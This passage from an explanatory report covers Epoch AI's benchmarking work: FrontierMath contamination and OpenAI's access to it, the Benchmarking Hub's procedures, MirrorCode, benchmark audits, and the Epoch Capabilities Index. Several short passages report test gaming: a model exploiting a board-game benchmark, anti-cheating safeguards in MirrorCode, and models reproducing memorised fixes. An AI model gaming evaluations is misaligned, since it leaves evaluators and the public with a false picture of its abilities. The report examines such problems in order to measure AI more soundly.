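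| Model and problem set | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 11% (3 of 28) | 25% (5 of 20) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% (7 of 28) | 55% (11 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

The GPT-5 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison of three models. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found no evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro was overfitted, meaning better at the problems available to OpenAI than at similar ones. Epoch AI found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant.

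All three models did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never received, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. But the gaps are wide enough to suggest that the withheld problems were easier, which could hide a modest benefit from training. In Tiers 1 to 3, scores were higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. It lacks the solutions to only 53 problems in those tiers, so chance could easily produce a ten-point difference, but the scores are also consistent with a true advantage of more than 20 points. The comparison makes wholesale memorisation very unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller effect. A better check would be whether the same gaps appear in models from Google or Anthropic, which never had access to the problems.

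The errors Epoch AI found in its 2026 audit provide another check for memorisation. A model that had memorised the reference answers would have repeated the wrong ones and received points for them. But GPT-5.5's score rose sharply after Epoch AI corrected the test, so the model had probably worked out its own answers to many of the faulty problems.

Holdout sets also become less secret with use. Epoch AI has to send each problem to a company's computers to test that company's model, and it tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. After the first test, the safeguard depends partly on the company not keeping or studying the problems.

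### Steering development with the test

A company can also benefit from a test without training on it, by running the test on many experimental models and keeping the changes that raise the score. The verbal agreement that Besiroglu described covered only training. McAleese said that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all", but his statement did not cover later models.

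A holdout set is of little use against steering. A change that helps a model with the 250 problems its developers can test on will usually help it with the 50 similar held-out problems too. The improvement in mathematics would be real, but mathematics might then advance faster than other abilities, and a forecaster relying on FrontierMath would overestimate AI progress in general.

No direct evidence shows that OpenAI steered its models in this way. If it did, the advantage did not last. On Tier 4, models from Google and Anthropic have since come close to OpenAI's or beaten them. But both companies could have written or bought hard problems of their own, so their success does not show that access to FrontierMath was worthless.

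### The cost of the secrecy

The harm from non-disclosure is much easier to establish, because Epoch AI has acknowledged it. Many mathematicians contributed without knowing that an AI company would own their problems, so they could not consider this when deciding whether to help. For a month after the o3 announcement, readers had no official account of OpenAI's access. In June 2025 Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models".

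The critics also blamed OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims that AI is close to human-level intelligence, told Meyer's colleague Jeremy Kahn that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI, how much competitive advantage it had gained, and whether it had trained on the material, even indirectly. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about training when he published his article on 21 January, but McAleese's denial was public by the 24th.

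Rute (2025), in an online discussion among users of the proof-checking language Lean, agreed that Epoch AI had made "a huge mistake" but thought people were being far too hard on it. He pointed out that until recently most benchmarks were public and any company could train on them. He is right that FrontierMath was better protected than those tests. But readers know when a test is public and can discount the scores, while readers of the first FrontierMath paper had no reason to discount OpenAI's.

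They also had little other evidence, because they could not see most of the problems. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post about the scores, discussed what an outsider should conclude if a new model jumped to 60%. The model might have become much better at research mathematics, or it might have solved more problems that turned out to be unexpectedly simple. Glazer had noted in December that some problems were only at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. When a test is secret, the public depends on its builder to explain what a score means, so it needs to know who funds the builder.

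### What Epoch AI changed

In January 2025 Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they began work, and to disclose both publicly. In June it added that it would keep ownership of its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them, by publishing them or by letting any company pay to use them. It also promised not to release a benchmark without naming its funders.

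The new rules did not cover Tier 4, which Epoch AI released the following month with OpenAI as the only company given access. But Epoch AI disclosed the arrangement this time, and its page for the current version of the test still has a notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Epoch AI also stated how many problems OpenAI holds when it reported the Tier 4 records of GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

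Other funders have paid for some of the later work. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath, and support from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences for the Open Problems pilot. OpenAI has remained a client, and as of November 2026 the page lists two engagements with it from that year, one for the FrontierMath data audit and one for an Open Problems verifier. OpenAI therefore had a commercial relationship with Epoch AI over an audit that raised the scores of OpenAI's models. But the audit barely changed the models' ranking, so it is hard to see any favouritism in the outcome.

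Epoch AI has also expanded its work for OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. Epoch AI ran evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and in 2026 it tested Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. Google DeepMind researchers also helped develop the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of AI ability.

Epoch AI's work for xAI shows how it now handles such a relationship. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate its Grok 4 model and provided computing credits. Epoch AI disclosed both, signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full control over publication. It reported that Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 and that technical errors affected eight of the 48 problems.

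An early 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding* page listed the FrontierMath work for OpenAI but didn't mention that the company had access to the problems. On the current page, Epoch AI commits to disclosing any industry sponsorship or data access agreement. The page gives amounts for nearly all the listed donations but for none of the work done for companies, so readers can see which AI companies pay Epoch AI but not how much of its income comes from them. It may also leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

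## Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub

FrontierMath is one of many tests with results on Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub. Outside researchers wrote many of the others. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and copies results for the rest from other organisations, so it often has to interpret scores on tests it neither wrote nor ran.

### From two tests to a large collection

Epoch AI launched the hub in November 2024 with two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, the hardest part of MATH. It chose them because they were convenient to run, not yet saturated and already popular with people who test models.

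Three months later, Epoch AI rebuilt the system. According to its *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), the new version stored the prompt, the model's response and the score for every question, while a typical leaderboard gives only an average. It covered old and new models, large and small, and Epoch AI could often add a new model on the day of its release. It also linked each score to the model's developer, its release date and, in some cases, an estimate of its training compute. Forecasters need these links to plot scores against release dates, which shows how fast models improve, and against compute, which shows how much of the improvement comes with scale.

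Epoch AI then added its mock AIME, FrontierMath and a programming test called SWE-bench Verified to the tests it runs, and also began to collect outside results. For outside results, it prefers tests that resemble economically valuable work, are run carefully, and would cost too much to run in-house. It takes the scores from official leaderboards or original publications and records where each came from. Anyone can download the data, which lists in-house and outside runs in separate tables.

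### One evaluation, step by step

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the project's code from before a human fixed the problem, and has to write its own fix.

When choosing which models to test, Epoch AI gives priority to new releases from the leading developers, followed by models that anyone can download, models from outside the US and models with a known or estimated training compute. It tests the version that the developer has tuned to follow instructions and leaves the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, at the developer's default.

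The rest of the procedure comes from Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The prompt contains the problem report, a description of the available tools, the token budget and an instruction not to change the project's tests, which determine whether the fix works. The model can type commands and has two tools for editing files, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. After each action, it sees the result and a reminder of its remaining budget. The budget is two million tokens of new input and output, plus 20 million tokens of reread input. Models rarely reach either limit unless they get stuck in a loop.

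Epoch AI runs the benchmark in Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK government developed for testing AI. Each problem has its own isolated environment with no internet connection. Epoch AI deletes any project history later than the problem report, because it contains the human fix. When the model has finished, Inspect runs the project's tests. The score is the share of 484 problems that the model fixes. Epoch AI leaves out the other 16 of the 500 because they do not run reliably on its computers. Leaving them out has little effect; GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard would have changed from 59.9% to 59.8%.

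Finally, Epoch AI publishes the log, which includes every exchange with the model, the token counts and the scoring of each answer. Visitors must prove they are human, to keep software that gathers text for training from collecting the questions. Epoch AI repeats the whole process on shorter tests, running most models on GPQA Diamond 16 times.

### The same model with different scores

Epoch AI has measured or collected the effects of changing several steps in this procedure. Some of the figures below come from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an Epoch AI review of the test. Tau-bench, in the last row, is a test in which the model deals with a simulated customer.

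| Model and test | What changed | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, GPQA Diamond | Prompt and temperature | 74% to 80% |
| Claude 3.7, SWE-bench Verified | Custom agent software added | 62.3% and 70.2% |
| GPT-4o, SWE-bench Verified | One agent program replaced by another | 23% and 33.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI's tools or the agent program DeepSeek used | 33% and 57.6% |
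| A MiniMax model, tau-bench | Standard interface or MiniMax's own | 23 points apart |

The prompt made the least difference. Its six-point range is within what repeated runs of the same set-up can produce on such a short test. The agent software, or scaffold, made a much larger difference. For R1-0528, the gap between scaffolds equals about one unit of ability on the logistic scale. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools Epoch AI gave them, and so failed the problem regardless of what they knew about programming.

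A similar fault affected simpler tests. Guessing among GPQA Diamond's four options should score 25%, but Epoch AI measured Yi-34B-Chat at 15% because the model often did not put its answer in the required form. Even when every model is tested with the same settings, weaker and older models lose more points to formatting and unfamiliar tools. A trend line that starts with them will rise partly because later models follow instructions better, and may overstate how much models improved at science or programming.

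A model's score also depends on which company runs it. Anyone can host a model with downloadable weights, and several companies usually do. Epoch AI tested popular open models through different hosts and found that scores differed for every model. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests when they were busy. Amazon's service did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model did equally well at "low", "medium" and "high". The experiment counted failed requests as wrong answers, which exaggerates the differences compared with the hub, where Epoch AI normally clears such errors before publishing. Hosts did worst with the newest models, which testers most want to measure quickly.

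A standard scaffold is good enough for comparing models, but measuring the most that AI can do requires the best software available, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Since February 2026, Epoch AI has also been able to run SWE-bench Verified with those two products.

### What the hub adds to the data

Test builders often leave out the information that would explain such differences. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their settings, costs and failures. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and none disclosed the cost of its runs. Ghaderi did the scoring alone in one pass, so the exact average is uncertain, but missing cost figures are hard to misjudge. The hub's logs contain much of the information missing from those papers.

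Other researchers can also use the logs to answer questions that Epoch AI did not ask. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR took fixes by five models from the hub and paid four people who maintain the projects to review them. The maintainers would have rejected many fixes that had passed the tests. The logs contained the fixes themselves, which a published percentage would not have shown, so METR did not have to run the models again.

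The other main benefit is being able to retest models. On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI made major changes to its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch reran key models and took the earlier set-up's scores off its default chart. Without the reruns, the upgrade would have looked like a sudden advance in AI.

### Where the comparison breaks down

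Epoch AI reran only the key models, so the new series has fewer models than the old one. Its coverage is selective in general because its first priority is state-of-the-art models. The data therefore suit a chart of the best score at each date better than a study of typical models.

Developers also determine what Epoch AI can test. It has no in-house results for Google's PaLM or Gopher because it could not run them. The hub dates each model by its release, so a model that a company holds back for six months appears six months later on the chart.

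Epoch AI doesn't publish full logs for some of the benchmarks outsiders would most like to check. It has kept the MATH Level 5 logs off the site because of copyright discussions, and for FrontierMath it shows only the answers to ten public questions. In February 2025 Epoch AI said it would soon publish the exact version of the code behind each run. Its FAQ still describes this as a plan, though the code it does publish is very close to what it used.

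Epoch AI has much less detail about outside results and relies on whoever ran the test. These results can differ widely from its own. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take three points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not say which, because test administrators often do not report their prompt and temperature.

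Epoch AI later compared developers' GPQA scores with its own and found that they matched. The comparison leaves out this case because Epoch AI included only the best model it had tested from each developer. Seven of the eight outside scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's. The average difference was only about one point, which could be due to chance or a slightly more favourable set-up. Mixing outside and in-house scores on GPQA Diamond therefore usually does little harm, but a forecaster cannot assume the same for programming tests, where the choice of scaffold affects scores much more.

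Epoch AI computes a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from these mixed results. For each test, Epoch AI uses a model's highest score across different settings and hosts. This reduces the effect of a bad set-up, but it also favours models that people have tested more often, since more runs give more chances of a lucky high score.

### MirrorCode

As older tests saturated, Epoch AI built more of its own. The largest of these outside mathematics is MirrorCode, which measures how big a software project AI can complete alone. METR co-developed the test, and *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) notes that METR also paid for it. Rein is one of the test's three authors.

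The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original with any input and observe the output, and it has the documentation and some example tests. Its version must produce exactly the original's output on hundreds or thousands of tests. According to Epoch AI, about a third of these tests stay hidden, so a model cannot pass by storing a table of known answers. Epoch AI also copies the finished code to a separate computer environment without the original program, so the code cannot call it. None of the agents that Epoch AI instructed to cheat succeeded.

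The 25 programs include bioinformatics tools, programming language interpreters and compression software. One of them, gotree, has about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that recreating it would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Strictly, the model failed, because the benchmark requires passing all 2,001 tests and the best AI versions passed 2,000. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, which seems fair when the failure involves one obscure command. The human estimate is weaker, because its upper end is 8.5 times its lower end, a gap equal to nearly two years of progress at METR's original doubling time.

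When the full benchmark appeared in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Clark (2026) quotes the developers' finding that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, which gives the new test an earlier point of comparison.

MirrorCode allows large budgets by design. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas many programming tests allow $1 to $10 per task. The public leaderboard now stops each attempt after seven days, leaves out the smallest programs and uses two programming languages per program instead of up to six. Epoch AI warns that leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with those in its paper.

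The original programs are open source, and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had memorised, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the success, though it may explain some. A reader of the newsletter objected that most of the programs are collections of simple, separate functions with little overall architecture. The models also have a working original to copy, which is a far more exact specification than most programmers get. MirrorCode is good evidence that AI can do very long tasks when success is easy to check, but much weaker evidence about projects where someone still has to work out what to build.

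### Games, furniture and Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has built several other tests around long or practical tasks. In SpireClimb, the model plays the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on a screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of games, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The game could therefore be considered nearly saturated or mostly unsolved, depending on the difficulty level.

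The game is nearly ten years old, so the models know a lot about it. The testers therefore tried its sequel, released in 2026. The sequel's hardest level is easier than the original's. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at that level, so knowledge of the old game does not account for all of the model's success.

In another test, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, experiment design and short research reports. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would and had one attempt per task. None reliably met Epoch AI's standards, and the models were weakest where the work needed broad judgement. The tasks are unusually realistic because Epoch AI knows the work well. But it also set the standard for replacing its own staff, and another employer might accept work that Epoch AI rejected.

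Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists further tests of tasks that models could not yet do: spotting mistakes in furniture assembly and automating AI research. Stewart also reports that Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark. New tests can have faults that nobody notices until a sufficiently capable model exploits them.

### Auditing other people's tests

On 8 October 2026 Epoch AI announced Benchmark Reviews, which aims to give readers consistent information about the quality of benchmarks. Epoch AI labels each benchmark "Verified" or "Flawed", or reports that there is not enough information to judge. Later that month Mantell and Stewart reported a new batch of reviews, in which one benchmark was Verified, three were Flawed and four lacked enough information.

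The hub now labels SWE-bench Verified as Flawed, a reversal of Epoch AI's earlier view. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated its error rate at 5% to 10%. They found 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. They then assumed that a similar share of the other problems that few or none of the systems could solve were invalid.

OpenAI's audit in February 2026 gave a higher figure. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 problems that GPT-5.2 repeatedly failed and found 59.4% of them flawed. That is 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole set. Many of the faulty tests required a specific function name that could not be inferred from the prompt. OpenAI also found models reproducing the original human fixes exactly, which suggests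 the fixes were in their training data.

Later scores make this more worrying. By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* results page of Vals AI, another testing organisation. The model therefore failed only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. Unless Vals AI had repaired the tests or OpenAI had judged them too harshly, the model had probably been exposed to some of the answers. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated.

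### Builder, tester and auditor

Other organisations, such as Vals AI, also build and run their own tests. Epoch AI also audits rivals' tests, which gives it a possible conflict of interest, because a "Flawed" label on an established programming test makes MirrorCode look more attractive. Its record so far does not suggest favouritism. It published the high error rate in FrontierMath and downgraded a test that it had recommended and run for more than a year.

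Running tests also prepares people to audit them, because someone who has read thousands of logs can see where able models fail for strange reasons, which isn't visible from the questions alone. Yet Epoch AI's first estimates of the problems in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified were too low, and in both cases OpenAI found evidence that the problems were larger.

Audits also affect Epoch AI's own trend. When it knows a benchmark's error rate, Epoch AI rescales the scores in its index so that a model that answers every sound question correctly scores 100%. If it did this for SWE-bench Verified, a score of 80% would become 84% with an error rate of 5%, and 95% with an error rate of 16%. The two adjusted scores differ by about 1.3 units on the logistic scale. The same organisation would have judged the errors, adjusted the scores and interpreted the trend.

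Outsiders can check MirrorCode more easily than FrontierMath, because Epoch AI has published the scaffold and 22 of the 25 programs. But few academics could afford to repeat the work for every new model. The leaderboard requires 90 attempts per model, which would cost about $23,000 if each attempt cost as much as the gotree run.

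## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub covers dozens of tests, but each is useful for only a short time, so old and new models have often taken different ones. For example, Meta's Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, scored 70% on GSM8K's school word problems, while GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 25% on FrontierMath. These scores don't show how far apart the two models are. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates the capabilities of all the models and the difficulties of all the tests together, which puts the models on one scale, with Llama 2-70B at about 114 and GPT-5 at about 150.

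### How the scale works

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the index:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic curve, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%.

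The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's example compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by each slope and applying the logistic curve gives expected scores of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model at 140 would be expected to score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper test is better at separating models of nearly equal capability, but it saturates sooner.

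Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data on three mathematics benchmarks, Llama 2-70B has a score only on GSM8K, on which GPT-5 was not tested. But Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 82% on GSM8K and 4% on the mock AIME, and o3-mini scored 77% on the mock AIME and 11% on FrontierMath. If all three benchmarks are assumed, for simplicity, to have a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes the mock AIME 4.7 units harder than GSM8K, and FrontierMath 3.3 units harder than the mock AIME. Llama 2-70B is 0.8 units above GSM8K and GPT-5 is 1.1 units below FrontierMath, so GPT-5 is about 6.1 units more capable than Llama 2-70B.

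GPT-5 also scored 87% on the mock AIME, and a calculation from that score gives 5.7 units. Real data allow many such comparisons between models, and their results never agree exactly. The index consists of the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together.

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 20-point gap corresponds to a rise from 7% to 87% on the mock AIME and from 1% to 25% on FrontierMath.

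### Credible intervals and who gets a score

The current version of the index is Bayesian. Epoch AI starts with almost no assumptions about how capable any model is and works out which combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes are plausible given the scores. A model's published ECI is its average capability across those combinations. The 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of the model's capability estimates. The calculation ignores release date, training compute and developer, so it does not favor newer models.

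The fit also allows for more noise in some tests than in others, and for less noise near the ends of the scale. If scores on a test typically miss the prediction by ten points when the prediction is 50%, they should miss by only about three when it is 98%.

To get an ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for things like lucky guesses. Four scores near zero would show that the model was below the level of all four tests, but not how far below. Once a model qualifies, Epoch AI uses all its scores, including the extreme ones.

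The two anchor models have no credible interval because Epoch AI has fixed their scores. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors, and the intervals are wider for models further from them. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the interval is 148.6 to 150.8 for GPT-5.1 and 120.8 to 130.1 for the original GPT-4.

### The Rosetta Stone paper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, using an earlier and simpler way of fitting the formula. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. On the paper's raw scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. One unit on that scale equals roughly 24 points on the published index.

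Google DeepMind paid for the research, and two of the five authors worked there. The company had an interest in the result, since the index ranks its models against its competitors'. The choice of tests could have favoured it, because Gemini models did better than the formula predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. But OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked first, and the same formula applies to every developer's models.

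Epoch AI has more control over the index than it had over FrontierMath, whose problems OpenAI owned. It publishes the index under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the results with credit, and the code behind the paper is public. Anthropic has adapted the method to build the AECI, an in-house version that includes many internal benchmarks. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR has used the AECI to estimate how much progress at Anthropic has accelerated.

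**Forecasts.** The best models improved by 0.55 raw units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the published index. Ho and colleagues extended this trend by three years, which gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. They also found that a model's capability predicted the logarithm of its METR time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Based on that relationship, the best models in October 2028 would have a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

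The 17 weeks appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, since the conversion formula puts a capability of 4.4 at roughly 1,900 hours. Seventeen such weeks would be about 2,900 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. The conversion is very sensitive to the capability score, and another 0.1 units lengthens the time horizon by 45%. Ho and colleagues called the forecast naive because it takes no account of what drives progress. Growth in computing power might slow down, or AI might speed up AI research. They found that the same method, applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because it could not account for the arrival of reasoning models.

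**Algorithmic progress.** Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. To measure this, Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k ln F + b

In this model, capability equals k ln F + b, where F is the training compute, k is the capability gained for each unit of ln F, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across groups of models. Each group contains models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes, so only compute should affect their relative capability. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The ln F needed for a given capability therefore falls by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, each year, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of about six.

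The estimate of k comes from only 12 models, in three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold annual improvement. The Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold one because they give a smaller k, which means that compute accounts for less of the progress and better methods for more. Across all three generations, the plausible range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. The method also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale of compute, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to check. The sixfold figure is broadly consistent with earlier research, but this calculation would be weak evidence on its own.

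If AI began to automate AI research, progress might speed up abruptly, and forecasters would want to know quickly. Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could detect this. They simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, generated benchmark scores for the simulated models, and estimated the models' capabilities from those scores alone. They then fitted a line with one bend to the leading models' estimated capabilities and checked whether it became steep enough after the bend. With moderate noise, the method detected the acceleration within two to three months.

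The method for detecting accelerations also raised many false alarms. In simulated worlds with no acceleration, it found one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. For someone who starts out thinking an acceleration is 50% likely, an alarm would raise that probability to only about 72%, even if the method never missed a real one. Ho and colleagues recommended using the method to decide what to investigate further.

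On the real data, the best-fitting bend was in April 2024. Progress was 1.95 times as fast after that as before, just short of the preset threshold of two times.

### From 6 points a year to 14

Epoch AI has since become more confident that progress sped up. In a later analysis, it found an acceleration in the index in 2024 and noted a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October of that year. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the ten record-setting models that did not reason before answering and another to the 13 that did. The line for the non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year, and the line for the reasoning models rises by 14.

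Sorting the models by type accounts for part of the contrast. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the second line was already almost five points above the first, so the data show a one-off jump as well as faster growth afterwards. Ho and colleagues estimated that growth sped up in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released a reasoning model. If that date is right, reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, but an estimate based on so few leading models could easily be wrong by several months.

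These are some of the record-setting models in the September data:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
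| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July, scored within 1.5 points of Claude Fable 5, so the ranking at the top was uncertain.

By mid-November the highest ECI was 173, according to *Claude Opus 4.5*, Epoch AI's results page for that model. This was above the September trend line's projection of 168 for that date, but within the 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174.

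The comparison is inexact because the published values had changed in the meantime. Claude Opus 4.5 had gone from 150.0 to 152, and Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.8* lists that model at 160, up from 157.7. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so new scores for one model can shift the values of others. A change of method may also have contributed, since the September analysis estimated its uncertainty by refitting the index to resampled data. At 14 points a year, a two-point revision equals about seven weeks of progress. People who bet on when the index will reach a certain value should therefore also agree on which edition of the data will settle the bet.

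### Whether every point is worth the same

The rise from 6 to 14 points a year means that progress more than doubled in speed only if a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Statisticians call such a scale an interval scale. Celsius is one, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 30 to 40. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that the ECI is not an interval scale. He accepted that it puts models in roughly the right order, but thought that the sizes of the gaps between them come from the formula and not from the models.

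Under the logistic curve, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. These values come from the choice of curve rather than from research on AI, and a different curve would give different ones. Lewis conceded that replacing the curve for every test at once makes little difference. Epoch AI had tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling, which fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve.

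He was more concerned about the assumption that all the tests follow the same curve, apart from their difficulty and slope. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all rise with general capability in the same way. Without that assumption, the data show only how the models rank, and an analyst could stretch or compress any part of the scale. For instance, if a point above 137 were worth 43% as much as a point below 137, the same benchmark scores would show steady progress with no acceleration.

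Lewis also suggested how such a distortion might have arisen. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the day, and many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. The index may therefore have shifted towards the strengths of reasoning models just as those models arrived. He found that the slopes of the newer benchmarks were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of the older ones, as this explanation predicts. He doubted that METR's trend was independent confirmation, because METR's tasks may have changed in a similar way.

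He did not regard this as proof. The new benchmarks might really be steeper, in which case the formula would have corrected for that properly. Or the older tests might look shallow because most models in the data score near the maximum on them. Epoch AI could test the idea by scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release. Lewis's explanation would look much stronger if the acceleration then disappeared. If it remained, tests written for the new models could not have caused it.

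Epoch AI says in its FAQ that the scale is linear, and that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This mostly restates the assumption, and it fits badly with what people found impressive. Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by it. They suggested that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data had made the estimates for the older models unreliable. Lewis took the mismatch as a sign that the gaps have no fixed meaning.

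Epoch AI has a better answer in the link between the index and time horizons. When it launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that rate holds across the scale, each point represents the same proportional increase in the length of tasks models can do, and progress accelerated from 1.2 doublings a year to 2.8. "More than twice as fast" then has a definite meaning, but it applies to the length of certain software tasks, not to AI capability in general.

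Many uses of the index don't depend on equal gaps. Epoch AI used it to show that GPT-4 led all other models for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. Stretching the scale would not change these durations, because they depend only on which model was ahead and when. The result is also fairly robust to small errors. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, but GPT-4's lead would still have lasted 10 to 13 months if a slightly earlier or later model had ended it.

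Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have been four months and 8 points behind the best closed models. Lewis's objection applies only to the 8-point figure. Both figures may understate the true gap, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers tune downloadable models more aggressively for benchmarks than closed ones.

Forecasts of the index can also still be tested, because a prediction that some model will reach 180 by the end of 2027 will turn out right or wrong whether or not the points are equal. The objection applies to what people conclude from a correct forecast, for example that AI will have improved by the same amount as it did between two earlier dates.

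### Whether one number is enough

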